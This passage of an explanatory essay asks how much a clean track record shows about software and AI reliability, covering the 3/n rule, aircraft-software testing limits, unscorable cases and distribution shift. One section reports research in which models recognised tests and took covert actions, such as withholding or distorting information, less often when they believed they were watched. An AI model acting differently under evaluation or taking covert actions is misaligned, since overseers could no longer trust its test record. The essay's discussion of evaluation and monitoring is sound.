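A good record may be worth less for software than for a measuring instrument. A thermometer that is accurate at 10°C and 20°C will almost certainly be accurate at 15°C, because mercury expands smoothly. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that software lacks this continuity. It fails when particular events happen to combine, so a program could be right for inputs of 10 and 20 and absurdly wrong for 15.

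### The 3/n rule

Suppose a source has a probability p of failing on each case, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so high that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so statisticians rule out failure rates that high with 95% confidence. Setting

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

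The earlier samples of 300 molecules and 3,000 code changes followed this rule. Norman's 300 correct beliefs likewise rule out a failure rate above about 1%. One failure in n cases raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n.

The city's ten successful plans rule out only failure rates above 26%. The shortcut gives 30%, because it is less accurate when n is small. Littlewood and Strigini use another formula to judge how far people should trust a software development method that has always worked. Someone who starts with no idea of the success rate and then sees n successes in n attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). For the eleventh traffic plan, this is 11/12, or about 92%. That may be good enough for traffic lights, because the city can restore the old settings.

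### A billion hours without a failure

Rules for civil aircraft have long required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A limit this strict is reasonable because a large fleet accumulates many flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that a system that only just met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

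By the 3/n rule, showing that a system fails at most once per billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considered an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. If a system only just met it, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

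Programmers normally fix the bugs they find, so Butler and Finelli asked whether one could predict a program's eventual reliability from the resulting improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed its first few bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. But each remaining bug would take longer to appear than the last. At ten inputs per second, the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear, which is the same as the earlier figure by coincidence.

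Littlewood and Strigini found similarly diminishing returns in data from a military-style command and control system. Testers increased the total running time nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

Engineers can have reasons for confidence before testing begins, such as a simple design or a good record with similar products. But a test of only 1,000 hours without failure adds very little to that confidence when the goal is an even chance of running a million hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that anyone who believes a system meets that goal after such a test must have believed in roughly that level of reliability from the start. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that nobody had a way to demonstrate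 such extreme reliability for complex software before using it.

Software engineers still build aircraft controls. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a review of the debate, says that people can use such a system with limited confidence, decide against using it, or openly accept a higher risk, at least at first. Littlewood and Strigini regard accepting the risk as a political decision that engineers shouldn't disguise by overstating their evidence. They don't claim a universal limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

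Testing is much more practical for a system that people use rarely but can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. An AI system that advises on one major decision a day might qualify. But someone has to judge whether each answer is right, and if that takes an expert an hour, running the system faster doesn't help. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible, and that this made it more important to ask whether the program scoring them could be trusted.

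### When new cases differ from the old ones

The 3/n rule assumes that new cases resemble the ones people scored. Suppose an AI system gets 1% of easy questions wrong and 30% of hard ones. If 95% of the scored questions were easy, its recorded error rate will be about 2.5%. A user whose questions are half easy and half hard will see an error rate of 15.5%.

People can't always tell which questions will be hard for an AI system. *The Open-Box Fallacy* describes an experiment in which AI helped business consultants on many tasks, but on one complex task, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who didn't. Attackers can also create hard cases deliberately, as they did when they led KataGo into positions it misjudged.

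### The cases nobody could score

A track record leaves out the cases in which nobody could tell whether the source was right. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions and experts can score 900 of them. It gets 891 of those 900 right, or 99%. If it gets only 60 of the other 100 right, nobody will know, and its record will still be 99%.

People most need the record for those 100 questions, since they can check the others. But the record is a good guide only if the system is about as reliable on questions that are hard to check as on those that are easy to check. There is often reason to doubt this, since a question may be hard to score because it is hard to answer. Similarly, OpenAI's model may have made more mistakes in the mathematical results without formal proofs than in those with them.

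Experts can sort the scored questions by difficulty to check whether the system's accuracy falls as questions get harder. If it gets 99.9% of the easiest third right, 99% of the middle third and 98.1% of the hardest, its accuracy probably falls further on questions too hard to score. But nobody can tell how far without assuming the trend continues. For some questions, such as forecasts, people can wait until the answer is known and then add the result to the system's record.

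### Systems that recognise tests

A record from tests is also misleading if a system behaves differently when someone is testing it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Researchers call an AI system's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

*The Open-Box Fallacy* cites an experiment by Needham and colleagues (2025) on whether AI models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The model could often recognise a test when asked, but the experiment doesn't show that it behaved differently during one.

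In September 2025 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI published evidence that a model's behaviour can change when it recognises a test. They had trained models to consider a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting important information, before acting. In their tests, this training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more likely to believe they were being tested, and more common when they made them less likely to believe it. The researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

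Later that month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

Suppose a system passes 1,000 tests but recognises 900 of them as tests, and behaves well in those regardless of what it would do in real use. Only the other 100 are evidence about real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 3% rather than 0.3%. If it recognises all 1,000, its record sets no limit. Testers usually don't know how many it recognised, because a system can recognise a test without mentioning it.

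A company can test a system on real work by keeping all of the system's outputs and later examining a random sample. The system can't predict which outputs will be checked, and the sample comes from the cases the company actually has. This method doesn't help with outputs that nobody can score, and the company will discover some errors only after acting on them.

### When a record is enough

A post office can reasonably trust an AI system to read addresses based on its record. The system handles huge numbers of similar letters, and a person can check any of them in seconds. If it reads a random sample of 3,000 letters without an error, its error rate is probably below 0.1%. If a misread address costs $5 to fix, errors cost at most about half a cent per letter.

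The same clean record would be far too short if an error could cause $10 billion of damage. An error rate of 0.1% would mean an average loss of $10 million per decision. A longer record would help, but if even one failure would be unacceptable, people can't learn the failure rate by waiting for failures.

Even a long record can go out of date when a developer updates the system or its inputs change, as when new soil moisture values disrupted ECMWF's AI weather model. Users therefore have to keep scoring the system and be able to stop using it. *The Open-Box Fallacy* says societies treat surgeons similarly. Patients don't need a theory of how a surgeon's brain works, but hospitals monitor results and authorities can withdraw a surgeon's licence.

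Medical AI often lacks this kind of follow-up. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a review that found that only 9% of the documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration included a study designed to follow the device after its release. Hospitals can do some of this checking themselves. A hospital that checks 100 of a program's answers a day should notice within a few days if the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, because it will find about five errors a day instead of one.
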